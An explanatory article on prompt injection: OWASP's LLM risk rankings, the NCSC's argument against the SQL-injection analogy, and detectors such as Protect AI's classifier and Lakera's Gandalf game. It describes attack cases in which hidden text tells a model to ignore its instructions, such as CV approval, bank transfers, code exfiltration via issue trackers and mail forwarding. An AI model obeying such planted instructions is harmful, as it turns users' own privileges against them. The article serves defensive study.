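# Prompt injection as the top security risk of language models: OWASP's ranking and the dispute over detection products

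## What prompt injection is and how OWASP's list came to put it first

Prompt injection is text that makes an application act against its developer's intentions because the language model inside the application treats that text as an instruction. These applications run on large language models (LLMs), which continue a given text. They include support chatbots, email assistants, document summarisers, and agents that send messages or make purchases. The software developer Simon Willison named the problem in 2022. Since 2023 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has put it first among the risks to LLM applications, most recently in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Several companies sell products that try to detect it, and security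 practitioners dispute how much those products help, which is a separate question from whether the risk deserves first place.

### A CV with hidden text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who screens CVs with an LLM. Its author, David C, is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research.

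The developer of the recruiter's tool writes an instruction once, such as "score whether this CV meets our requirements". For each candidate, the application joins the text of the CV to that instruction and sends both to the model as a single prompt. One candidate has added a line that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and has hidden it, for instance in white type on a white page. The recruiter who opens the file sees nothing odd, but the software that extracts the text ignores colour, so the line goes into the prompt with everything else. The model continues the text it receives, and an approval is a likely continuation of a prompt that includes an order to approve the candidate. The application then records the approval as the candidate's score.

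The code ran as written, and no password leaked. David C says the mistake is in the design, because developers join their own words to a stranger's and then treat the model's response as though a firm boundary separated the two. OWASP (2023) included the same scenario in a July 2023 draft, and OWASP (2024) added a variant in which the candidate splits the instruction into pieces that take effect once the model reads them together.

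The candidate never touches the recruiter's system, so this is indirect injection, in which the hostile text arrives in content the model reads, such as a file, an email or a web page. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. OWASP's example is someone who tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. Indirect injection is harder to guard against because the user has done nothing wrong and may never learn what happened. In August 2023, David C imagined such a case in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. An attacker sends a transaction request to a customer whose bank provides an LLM assistant, and hides an instruction in the reference field. When the customer later asks the assistant whether they are spending more this month, the model reads the instruction among the transactions and sends the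 customer's money to the attacker.

In a jailbreak, unlike in prompt injection, a user gets a model to break its own rules of conduct, and this can happen without any developer's application. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term when they meant the other. Under Willison's definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are combined in one prompt. Confusion was common even among specialists. Sander Schulhoff wrote on the teaching site Learn Prompting of having misunderstood the difference until Willison and others debated it on X. The two can also occur together, as the programming site Real Python notes, because an attacker can phrase text planted in a web page as a jailbreak.

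OWASP has always counted jailbreaking as prompt injection. In 2023 it gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, and in the 2025 edition it defined jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. The category OWASP ranks first is therefore broader than the one Willison named, and a test set labeled "prompt injection" may contain many jailbreaks.

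### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, perhaps the attack that security professionals understand best. SQL is the language in which applications query databases. Suppose a website looks up candidates by surname and builds each query by inserting the visitor's entry between two quotation marks: `SELECT * FROM candidates WHERE surname = '...'`. Typing `Smith` returns the candidates with that surname. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first character closes the quotation early and the rest of the entry becomes part of the command, so data turns into an instruction, much as it did in the CV. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every candidate.

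Developers can fully prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The developer first defines the fixed SQL, with a placeholder for the visitor's entry, and passes the entry separately. OWASP's *Query Parameterization* explains that the database can then distinguish code from data whatever the user supplies. Given the hostile entry above, the database would look for a person whose surname is `' OR '1'='1` and find no match.

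An LLM has no equivalent of such a placeholder. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and repeatedly predicts the most likely next token. The developer's instruction and the candidate's hidden line are both earlier tokens in that sequence. A developer can wrap the CV in tags and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, and David C accepts that this makes attacks harder. But the tags and the warning are tokens too, so they influence the prediction alongside the hidden line and cannot override it. David C makes the same point about detecting injection attempts and about training models to rank instructions above anything in the data that looks like one. All of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

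The argument shows only that there is no guarantee against prompt injection. Any particular attack may still fail, and training might make successful attacks rare, so David C says there is "a good chance" that a proper fix never comes. In 2023 the wording was that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". A low success rate is less reassuring in security than in most fields, because an attacker who fails can reword the text and try again.

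SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. The NCSC's David C fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks as companies build LLMs into most of their software, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

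David C proposes treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of using the analogy. In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. The recruiter's tool fits this description because it has the power to approve applications, the candidate does not, and the hidden line lets the candidate use that power. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who authorized a request. An LLM is "inherently" confusable because it has no reliable way to identify whose words it is processing, so programmers cannot apply this fix.

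If a model will sometimes be fooled, the sensible course is to limit what the application can do, so that little harm results. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no tool that a stranger should not have. The recruiter's model might still write a glowing summary of a bad CV, but it could not book the interview. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the job may not suit an LLM.

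### OWASP and the first two editions of its LLM list

OWASP is an open community, backed by a US non-profit foundation, that publishes free security guides, tools and standards. It is best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks, which Jeff Williams first wrote in 2001, according to Steve Wilson in O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Most developers at the time had little idea how to secure a website, and the list showed them which risks to worry about first. OWASP likewise describes the LLM list as an awareness document that represents "a broad consensus" and gives newcomers a starting point. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, companies' security teams also use it as a checklist for threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) and red teaming (attacking the system themselves to find weaknesses).

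The LLM list began in the spring of 2023 as one person's project. Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, had been collecting papers and blog posts on LLM vulnerabilities and summarising them with ChatGPT. Wilson gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list, asked it for a draft Top 10 for LLMs in the same format, and sent the result to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams was encouraging. OWASP approved the project in May, and Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means* reported that the team had 15 core members, over 100 active contributors and over 400 community members that summer.

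They came from AI companies, security companies, cloud and hardware providers, and universities. According to OWASP (2023), they brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats, and voted in several rounds to narrow the list to ten. A sub-team and the public then reviewed each entry. Prompt injection ranked first in the July draft and in the August and October versions.

John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that when ranking the vulnerabilities, the team had weighed each one's sophistication and its relevance to how people use LLMs. Prompt injection came top because a developer will face it with any model and any use, while insecure plugin design came seventh because it affects only applications with plugins. The ranking therefore largely reflects exposure and does not measure how often attackers had succeeded or what the damage had cost.

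OWASP took longer over the second edition. OWASP (2024) scheduled a vote on entries for late June 2024, then a period for merging them, and then "Data Analysis & Voting for Ranking" in August. In the project's newsletter, OWASP (2024) urged all members to take part in the first vote, which opened with 34 candidates. OWASP planned to publish on 1 October but was still collecting votes until the 15th (OWASP, 2024), and it released the list on 18 November as the 2025 edition. In their covering letter, Wilson and Ads Dawson, the technical lead, credit brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners, and give no incident figures. The 2026 edition was the first for which OWASP (2026) reported testing expert opinion against thousands of real incidents.

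Much of the list changed between the two editions. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth place to second, insecure plugin design and model theft lost their separate entries, and OWASP added an entry on leaks of system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Prompt injection stayed first, but OWASP rewrote its entry in ways that affect what the ranking means.

OWASP's 2023 list defined prompt injection as an attacker manipulating a model through crafted inputs. One change in the 2025 list was to broaden the definition to any prompt that alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even by accident. In OWASP's example, a company puts an instruction in a job description to identify AI-written applications, and an applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by using an LLM to improve a CV.

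OWASP also reworded its statement about prevention. OWASP's *LLM01*, the web version of the 2023 entry, states that "there is no fool-proof prevention within the LLM", because models do not separate instructions from external data. In the 2025 edition, OWASP called it "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention" and gave the element of chance in how models work as the reason. The older explanation is better, because a model with all the randomness switched off would still read the candidate's hidden line as part of its prompt. David C's argument does not depend on chance either.

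OWASP also changed its recommended measures, including its advice on filtering, which bears directly on detection products. The July 2023 draft advised developers to filter out malicious prompts, but by October that advice had been removed. Version 1.1 recommended restricting the model's privileges, asking the user before sensitive actions such as deleting emails, labeling external content, and treating the model as an untrusted user. It also recommended periodically reviewing inputs and outputs by hand, which OWASP conceded was not a mitigation. The 2025 edition restored filtering as one of seven measures and kept least privilege and human approval.

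Along with that edition, OWASP announced its first sponsors, including Lakera, HiddenLayer, Lasso Security and Prompt Security (OWASP, 2024). Companies that sell protection for AI systems therefore help fund the list that ranks prompt injection first. This is a reason for some caution, but it is weak evidence that money shaped the ranking, because prompt injection had already been first for more than a year and the final vote had closed a month before the announcement. If security companies influenced the ranking, they probably did so more as contributors, a role they have had since 2023.

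### Detectors and how to score them

Filtering for prompt injection usually relies on a detector, a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be an attack and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A guardrail is a product that screens an LLM's inputs or outputs, usually with one or more detectors. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes guardrails as the most common mitigation against prompt injection. A detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

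A detector's recall and false positive rate don't mean much unless they are read together, with some idea of how rare attacks are. Suppose the recruiter receives 10,000 CVs, ten of them with hidden instructions, and runs a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. On average it will flag nine of the ten attacks and about 100 honest CVs, so only about one flagged file in twelve contains an attack. Lowering the detection threshold might catch the tenth attack, but it would also flag more honest candidates.

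## Whether prompt injection deserves first place

The main argument for ranking prompt injection first is that the problem comes from how LLMs work. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI, as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). ReversingLabs, a software security firm, interviewed practitioners about the 2026 list. One of them, Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, made the same argument as the NCSC's David C, that mitigations lower the odds of a successful attack but never to zero.

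Because the flaw comes with the model, it is present wherever a model reads text that an outsider could have written. OWASP describes this as "everywhere" in its 2026 entry, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by Invicti, which sells application security testing. The entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video. It also covers text that an attacker plants in an assistant's long-term memory or in the documents it searches, where the text can affect every later conversation that draws on them.

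Prompt injection can do more damage when the target is an agent. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that a manipulated agent can do real harm, while a chatbot can give an embarrassing answer. He added that each tool an agent connects to gives attackers another possible way in. Jeremy London of Keeper Security said that most LLM applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that by 2026 the norm had become agents with memory, file access and the ability to take several steps on their own.

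Steve Wilson, now co-chair of the OWASP project behind the list, said that when it first came out, its contributors had only a general sense of how the models worked, and prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. That proved false, and Wilson now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Models are getting better at resisting manipulation, but Wilson thinks attackers are improving faster.

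All of this supports the claim that prompt injection is widespread and hard to remove, but it doesn't establish that prompt injection does more harm than the other nine risks on the list. Until 2026, OWASP had little data to check whether it does.

### The 2026 vote and the incident record

For the edition it released in early August 2026, the OWASP team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Using classifiers it built to read them, the team found that 6,639 records (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort, Wilson told ReversingLabs. "Incident" is a loose term here, because an entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw that someone found in a product, whether or not anyone exploited it.

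Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the final ranking and incident data for one quarter. The project leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the votes and the incident data differed widely.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but ranked by incidents alone it would not have made the top ten, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Misinformation, which covers false or unsupported output that a person or another program then acts on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket about it, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

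| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Votes and incidents, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | First in votes, outside the top ten in incidents |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Close agreement |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Close agreement |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom in votes, near the top in incidents |
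| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | |

Excessive agency, which rose to third, means that an application has more tools, wider permissions or more independence than it needs. Unbounded consumption, which rose the most, means that an attacker or a runaway agent can use up an application's computing budget.

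The order depends on what OWASP applied the weights to, as well as on the weights themselves. For example, if OWASP simply averaged ranks, and prompt injection came first in the votes and twelfth in the incidents, its score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where lower is better. Coming eleventh in the incidents would give it 3.5. A risk that came second in both would score 2.0 and take first place. Sensitive information disclosure looks like such a risk, since it ranks second and the votes and incidents agreed on it.

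So OWASP probably did something other than average the ranks. If it averaged scores, prompt injection could have stayed first by winning the vote by a wide margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that prompt injection scored 9 out of 10 in the vote and 1 in the incidents, and disclosure scored 6 and 8. The weighted averages would be 7.0 and 6.5, so prompt injection, with the higher score, would come first. A reader who knows only the ranks and the weights cannot tell how large its lead is. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing firm Citadelo, says that expert opinion kept prompt injection on top.

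### Whether good defence explains the low count

OWASP calls its explanation the "defense effect". Security teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so few successful attacks end up in public records, and the risk looks smaller there than it is. This is reasonable, since a town with high flood walls can have few floods even if its river is dangerous.

But the low count could have other explanations. The victim of an indirect injection may never notice it, and a company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers use, so an attack on one company's in-house assistant may never appear in them. Legal duties to report could help, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, described a European reporting deadline that took effect on 11 September 2026 as "aimed elsewhere".

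The incidents may also be in the data under other names. Suppose an email with a hidden instruction causes an assistant to send customer records to a stranger. This is prompt injection, but it is also sensitive information disclosure, and if the assistant didn't need the ability to send email, it is excessive agency as well. Whoever writes up the incident will know that the records leaked but may not know why. In the 2026 edition, OWASP arranges the ten risks in a diagram of rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle and impacts in the centre. An attack that passes through all three rings could be counted under a risk in any of them.

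Or attackers may not have tried very hard yet. Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected over 600,000 adversarial prompts, holds a similar view. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he wrote that there had been no really damaging cases so far, partly because few companies had deployed agents and partly because the agents weren't very good. He wrote this no later than January 2026, and agents have spread since.

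These explanations can all be partly true, but they affect the ranking differently. If incidents are missing or sit in other categories, prompt injection causes more harm than the count suggests. If attackers have not tried, the low count is accurate for now but is little help in predicting next year's. Only the defense effect would mean that the danger is large and companies are successfully holding it back.

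Better data could separate these explanations. The most useful would be logs of attempted injections from a broad sample of applications, with the outcome of each. Many attempts with few successes would suggest that defences are working, while few attempts would suggest that attackers lack interest. Comparing organisations by their spending on defence would also help. If OWASP is right, those that spend little should suffer many more successful attacks than those that spend heavily, after adjusting for how much each group uses agents. Insurers and incident-response firms hold confidential case files, and a count of the prompt injections in them would indicate how many go unreported. To check for misfiling, OWASP could take a few hundred of its 6,639 classified incidents and record the entry point and the consequence of each separately.

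Without such data, the defense effect is a hypothesis, and OWASP relies on it rather heavily. OWASP concluded that practitioners had underestimated the risk where incidents exceeded votes, as with misinformation, but that the record was incomplete where votes exceeded incidents. Both conclusions may be correct, but the second needs its own evidence, because the same reasoning could justify a high rank for any risk that experts fear but nobody observes. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of personal data, yet those leaks still appear in the incident record in large numbers.

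The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark that attackers are improving faster than models. If he is right, something other than the model must be keeping incidents down, perhaps tight permissions and human approval. That is possible, but it would make prompt injection a more manageable problem than "death and taxes" suggests. Citadelo goes further than OWASP and says that exploitation in production is becoming rarer, but a single count, the first of its kind, can't show a trend.

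### Attacks on record

The best-documented attacks of this period are demonstrations by researchers. OWASP's 2026 entry describes one, citing 2025 work by the security company Invariant Labs. The attacker plants text in a place that outsiders can write to but users trust, such as an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. The user's own assistant reads the text and acts with the user's credentials. *Why Read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 Now?* (2026), a Japanese-language column from NTT Data Intellilink, quotes the entry in English.

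In an attack through an issue tracker, a stranger could report a bug in a software project and include an instruction in the report. A developer later asks an assistant to go through the open reports. The assistant, which can also read the developer's private code, follows the instruction and copies that code to a place the stranger can see. OWASP lists dumped databases and altered settings in programming tools as other possible results. In each case the attacker could not have done the damage directly, and the developer made an ordinary request.

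A second case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that reads pages for the user. According to Schulhoff, Perplexity twice received a report of a prompt injection flaw and said it had fixed it, but the flaw was still there each time. Schulhoff saw a similar pattern in two programming tools, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, and concluded that companies can't patch such flaws without removing much of what makes the product useful. Schulhoff added that attackers had not yet used these flaws in real attacks.

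These cases are good evidence that prompt injection works against real products with real privileges, and that a vendor can fail to fix a flaw even when told exactly where it is. But they do not show that anyone has lost money or data to criminals. This is little evidence of harm for a risk that OWASP has ranked first since 2023, although in other areas of security researchers have often demonstrated attacks before criminals used them.

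### Which applications have something to lose

Schulhoff thinks most companies worry about prompt injection too much, and estimates that it is no concern in 99 per cent of cases. A user can get a chatbot with no tools and no database to write something offensive, but could get the same text from another model. A chatbot that retrieves documents is safe if the company's permissions let each user retrieve only what that user may see. An agent that writes and runs code is safe if it does so in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with no access to outside data.

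For Schulhoff, the dangerous case is an assistant that can both read and send email. A user asks it to read the day's messages and forward the operational ones to a chief of staff. One message contains an instruction to forward mail to an attacker. The assistant follows the instruction, and may also forward the operational messages as asked, so nothing looks wrong.

Schulhoff gives no survey to support the 99 per cent figure, which depends heavily on the conditions attached to it. Permissions and sandboxes themselves protect against a deceived model, and Schulhoff says most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities they see come from companies that neglected such measures. Permissions on retrieval also control only who can read a document, so an outsider who gets one into the collection may influence the answers given to everyone entitled to read it.

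An injection can matter even if the application has no tools, as long as someone relies on its output. The recruiter's CV screener from the previous section only produces a score, but a candidate who manipulates that score still gets an interview that should have gone to someone else. Schulhoff's argument works well for a chatbot whose only reader is the person typing into it, but such chatbots are a shrinking share of applications if London is right about agents. Schulhoff expects people to lose money and data as capable agents spread, so the disagreement with OWASP is partly about timing.

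### A vulnerability or a way in

Some practitioners object to the category itself because they see prompt injection as only a way to deliver an attack. To them, the vulnerability is what the application lets a deceived model do. Constantin similarly reports that the hardest problems in AI security now concern what an agent has permission to do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but that its permissions can be fixed and predictable even though the model is not. He said that if a deceived agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, the result is a minor logged event rather than a breach.

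This is sound advice for developers, but it goes too far as an argument about where the vulnerability lies. The email assistant in Schulhoff's example has to read and send messages to do what the user asked. A developer could limit it to particular recipients, but Schulhoff points out that this adds complexity and that it can be hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need. Even when an application has only the permissions its job requires, a stranger's email can make it misuse them. The remaining fault is that the model cannot tell the stranger's words from the user's, and "prompt injection" is a fair name for that.

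The objection does expose a weakness in the list. Prompt injection is a way into a system, excessive agency makes an attack worse, and misinformation is a harmful result. It isn't clear what it would mean to rank one of these above the others, and a count of harmful incidents will always favour the entries that are themselves harmful results. The top place for prompt injection is easy to defend as advice about what a designer should think of first when an application reads text from strangers, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the risk causing the most harm today.

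OWASP concedes much of the objectors' point in its recommendations. In the 2026 edition, it tells developers to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. It advises them to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit both what the model may do and where its output can go. Hayes noticed a change from the 2025 edition, in which OWASP still held out some hope for a model that resists deception. Citadelo notes that filtering stays among the measures, but lower in priority.

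In OWASP's announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, says companies should start with excessive agency because it is the risk on which expert judgement and the incidents agree most clearly. This seems right whether or not one accepts the ranking, since removing a permission that an agent doesn't need also protects against mistakes the agent makes without being attacked.

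Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, is less sure. Maccherone accepts the principle but expects the industry to respond with more gates and approval steps. These will work poorly, in Maccherone's view, because an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance. Maccherone would rather have systems that notice failures quickly and adapt, and argues that an agent needs considerable freedom to repair itself. The warning about approval steps is fair, but it has less force against the limits Hayes recommends, because a credential for one record opens only that record, however the agent behaves. Noticing a failure quickly also helps little if the failure is an email the agent has already sent.

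### The security companies behind the list

Many of the companies that contribute to or sponsor the list sell protection against the risks on it. Palo Alto Networks was one of OWASP's first sponsors, and a vice president for its AI security product said in OWASP's September 2026 announcement that the company was proud to contribute to the Top Ten. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list to potential customers and mentions the company's gold sponsorship. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company.

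The fees are modest. OWASP charges a company with more than 1,000 employees $35,000 a year for gold sponsorship, and a small start-up can become a silver sponsor for $7,500. The list is worth far more to sponsors if it influences what customers buy, and OWASP believes it does. In a March announcement, OWASP (2026) noted that larger firms had bought several former sponsors, including Lakera (bought by Check Point) and Prompt Security (bought by SentinelOne), and took this as a sign of the "foundational role" its frameworks had played in shaping the market.

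OWASP answers in *Become A Sponsor* that it designed the sponsorship programme to keep the project neutral, but that promise is not much of a safeguard. A better reply is that the 2026 advice is inconvenient for anyone selling a detector. Hayes, reading it as a developer would, concluded that developers should spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. But security companies sell products for that too. WitnessAI, a new gold sponsor, used the September announcement to call for controls on agents while they run.

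The vote deserves more scrutiny than the sponsorship money, because it makes up three quarters of the ranking and people who work on a threat all day may sincerely overrate it. The defense effect also helps security vendors, who can present many incidents as a reason to buy protection and few incidents as proof that it works. OWASP could test for bias in the vote by comparing the votes of security vendors' employees with those of people who build or run LLM applications for other businesses. If both groups put prompt injection first by a similar margin, there would be much less reason to suspect this bias.

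## What Lakera, Protect AI and other vendors claim for their detectors

Protect AI trained its detector largely on public data and released it for free. Lakera sells access to its detector, which it trains partly on text people typed while trying to beat a game. Larger security companies bought both start-ups in 2025.

### How a detector decides

An application sends incoming text to the detector before it reaches the LLM. Protect AI's detector is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, that the company fine-tuned (trained further) on prompts labelled as injections or as harmless. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 datasets as sources of the training material, along with attacks that Protect AI wrote after reading research papers and following security competitions.

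The detector first breaks the text into tokens. Protect AI's sample code keeps only the first 512, roughly 400 words of English, so a hidden line at the bottom of a two-page CV would go unchecked. For this reason, many products cut long texts into pieces. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the manual for the networking company's detector, describes overlapping pieces, so that a short instruction split by one cut can still appear whole in the next piece. Protect AI's open-source toolkit LLM Guard, which combines its model with dozens of other checks, can score a text sentence by sentence. Protect AI describes this as more accurate but slower.

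The classifier gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1, and the example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* sets the threshold at 0.5. The scanner returns the score and a verdict, and the developer's code blocks the text, logs it or lets it through.

Splitting a text gives the detector more chances to find an attack, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If each sentence of an honest CV had an independent 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm, a CV of 50 sentences would have about a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets its customers choose the threshold. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection* explains that its detector returns a score from 1 to 99 because some prompts are ambiguous, and a request for creative writing can look much like an attack.

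Protect AI acknowledges that its model works only in English, raises false alarms on system prompts, and does not detect jailbreaks. Its *NEW to LLM Guard* cites Willison's distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking, and explains that the company removed most jailbreaks from the training data because they need a separate classifier.

Lakera Guard covers both, and also looks for personal data and unwanted content. It is a commercial service, and neither the model nor most of its training data is public. Mozilla.ai's *Lakera Guard*, a guide for developers, describes how an application sends a message or a whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, to Lakera's servers. The service reports whether it flagged anything and can add one of five confidence levels for each detector that ran. Customers can also run it on their own machines. The service can check agents' actions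 as well as text. In *Lakera*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lakera's Sam Watts described screening these actions to make sure they follow the system's and the user's instructions.

### Gandalf

Lakera's best-known source of attacks is Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. It began at an internal hackathon, where one team of employees built defences for a model that held a secret and another attacked those defences. Lakera opened the attacking side to the public in May 2023.

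Lakera's *Who is Gandalf* explains the game's original seven levels. On the first, the model is given the password with no instruction to hide it. On the second, the system prompt instructs it to keep the password secret. The third level adds a filter that blocks any reply containing the password, and on the fourth a second language model checks whether the exchange reveals it. The fifth and sixth levels check the player's question instead, the fifth with a list of forbidden words and the sixth with another language model. The seventh combines several of these checks. Lakera was surprised at how easily players beat the sixth level, where its classifier was too lenient.

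The game produces labelled data with little manual work, because a Gandalf player proves that an attack worked by entering the right password. Someone who collects attacks normally has to judge whether each one worked. Lakera told players in a disclaimer that it might use their anonymised input to improve Gandalf and for its work on AI safety, according to a copy that a reader posted in the comments under Schneier on Security's *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills* (2023). Lakera now names Gandalf as a source of the databases behind Lakera Guard, along with customers' applications, open data and its own research.

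Lakera's figures for its game Gandalf vary with the date and with what it counts. About 20 days after the launch, Lakera reported close to 9 million interactions from over 200,000 users. By July 2024, it had counted over a million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses. In July 2026, Lakera's *Build AI security awareness with Gandalf* reported over 45 million prompts, still from "1M+" players. But in September 2025, Check Point (2025) had credited Gandalf with more than 80 million "adversarial patterns". Both figures could be right if a pattern can be a machine-made variant of a player's prompt or can come from a later game, but Check Point did not define the term.

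The number of attacks also overstates their variety. Eight per cent of early players got past the seventh level, compared with almost 17 per cent by July 2024. By then both players and Lakera had published working prompts, so some later players probably succeeded by copying them.

Accounts differ on whether some of this material leaked in 2023 or was never secret. *Security Oversight in Educational Chatbot Game Reveals Data Vulnerabilities* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, head of the Australian security consultancy Dvuln, found an unprotected dashboard that listed 18 million prompts and 4 million password guesses. O'Reilly could retrieve hundreds of thousands of the prompts, some of which contained players' email addresses, and warned that attackers could study them to defeat similar defences. Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, replied that the dashboard was a demonstration with a small,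 anonymised subset of prompts and no personal information, and that Lakera had taken it down "to avoid further confusion". The dashboard could have displayed a total without holding every prompt, which would explain the difference in size, but the email addresses are harder to reconcile with Haber's claim that it contained no personal information.

### What Lakera learned from its players

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), all of whom worked at Lakera, give the fullest public account of the company's thinking in *Gandalf the Red*. They object that testers of defences often use a fixed list of attacks, although real attackers change their wording after a failure, and often ignore how much a defence hinders legitimate users.

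Their alternative is a threat model called D-SEC, short for Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model. It treats attackers and ordinary users separately and follows each through a session, a series of prompts and replies. Security, *Q*, is the share of attackers who never succeed during their session. Utility, *R*, is the share of ordinary sessions that the defence never interrupts. A developer picks a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defence with the highest value of

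*V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*.

Suppose a strict defence stops 95 per cent of attackers and interrupts 30 per cent of ordinary sessions, while a mild one stops 85 per cent and interrupts 5 per cent. If λ, the weight given to leaving ordinary sessions uninterrupted, is 0.5, the mild defence scores 0.90 and the strict one 0.825. A bank that sets λ at 0.1 should choose the strict defence, which then scores 0.925 against 0.86 for the mild one.

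A detector looks much weaker when the count is of attackers who get through instead of attacks. If it catches 95 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, and Pfister and colleagues wanted the game to capture this learning.

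For five weeks in late 2024, Lakera ran a version of its Gandalf game that randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. It also varied the order of the middle levels. Lakera collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. To represent harmless use, it took 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public dataset and wrote 60 borderline but legitimate requests designed to set off the defences.

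Most of the defences blocked far more of the borderline prompts than of the ordinary ones. A false positive rate therefore depends on which harmless prompts the tester uses, and a company's IT help desk may receive many more suspicious-looking questions than a general chatbot does. Defences written into the system prompt also made the model's answers shorter and changed their content, even when it refused nothing. A count of blocked requests would not show this change. Shorter answers can be just as good, so the change only hints at lower quality.

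The evidence for combining defences is stronger. When Pfister and colleagues tested the last prompt of each session against a word filter, an LLM that judged the exchange, and a detailed system prompt, all three blocked the same attack only 14.5 per cent of the time. Each caught some attacks that the others missed. In the game, between 2.9 and 6.4 per cent of the players who reached the combined level beat it, depending on the task, and all of them had already beaten the separate defences. Blocking a prompt whenever any defence flags it also combines their false alarms, so the best combination for a given λ was often somewhat more lenient.

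They also tested a rule that ends a session after a set number of flagged prompts. With the combined defence and a limit of three, the rule stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had escaped every defence that checked prompts one at a time, because the players had usually failed several times before succeeding. To estimate the effect on ordinary users, the team assembled artificial sessions from the 60 borderline prompts, so the evidence on how many real customers the rule would lock out is weaker than the evidence on attackers.

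These results don't measure Lakera Guard, because the defences were simple ones built for the game. Pfister and colleagues also warn against using the results to rank those defences, because they put more work into some than others.

### From a password to an agent

A password game can show how inventively people word their attacks and how they adapt after a refusal. Both matter for indirect injection too, since someone who plants an instruction in a web page can use many of the same phrasing tricks. However, Pfister and colleagues considered only attackers who send text to the model directly, and they accept that password extraction is a narrow task.

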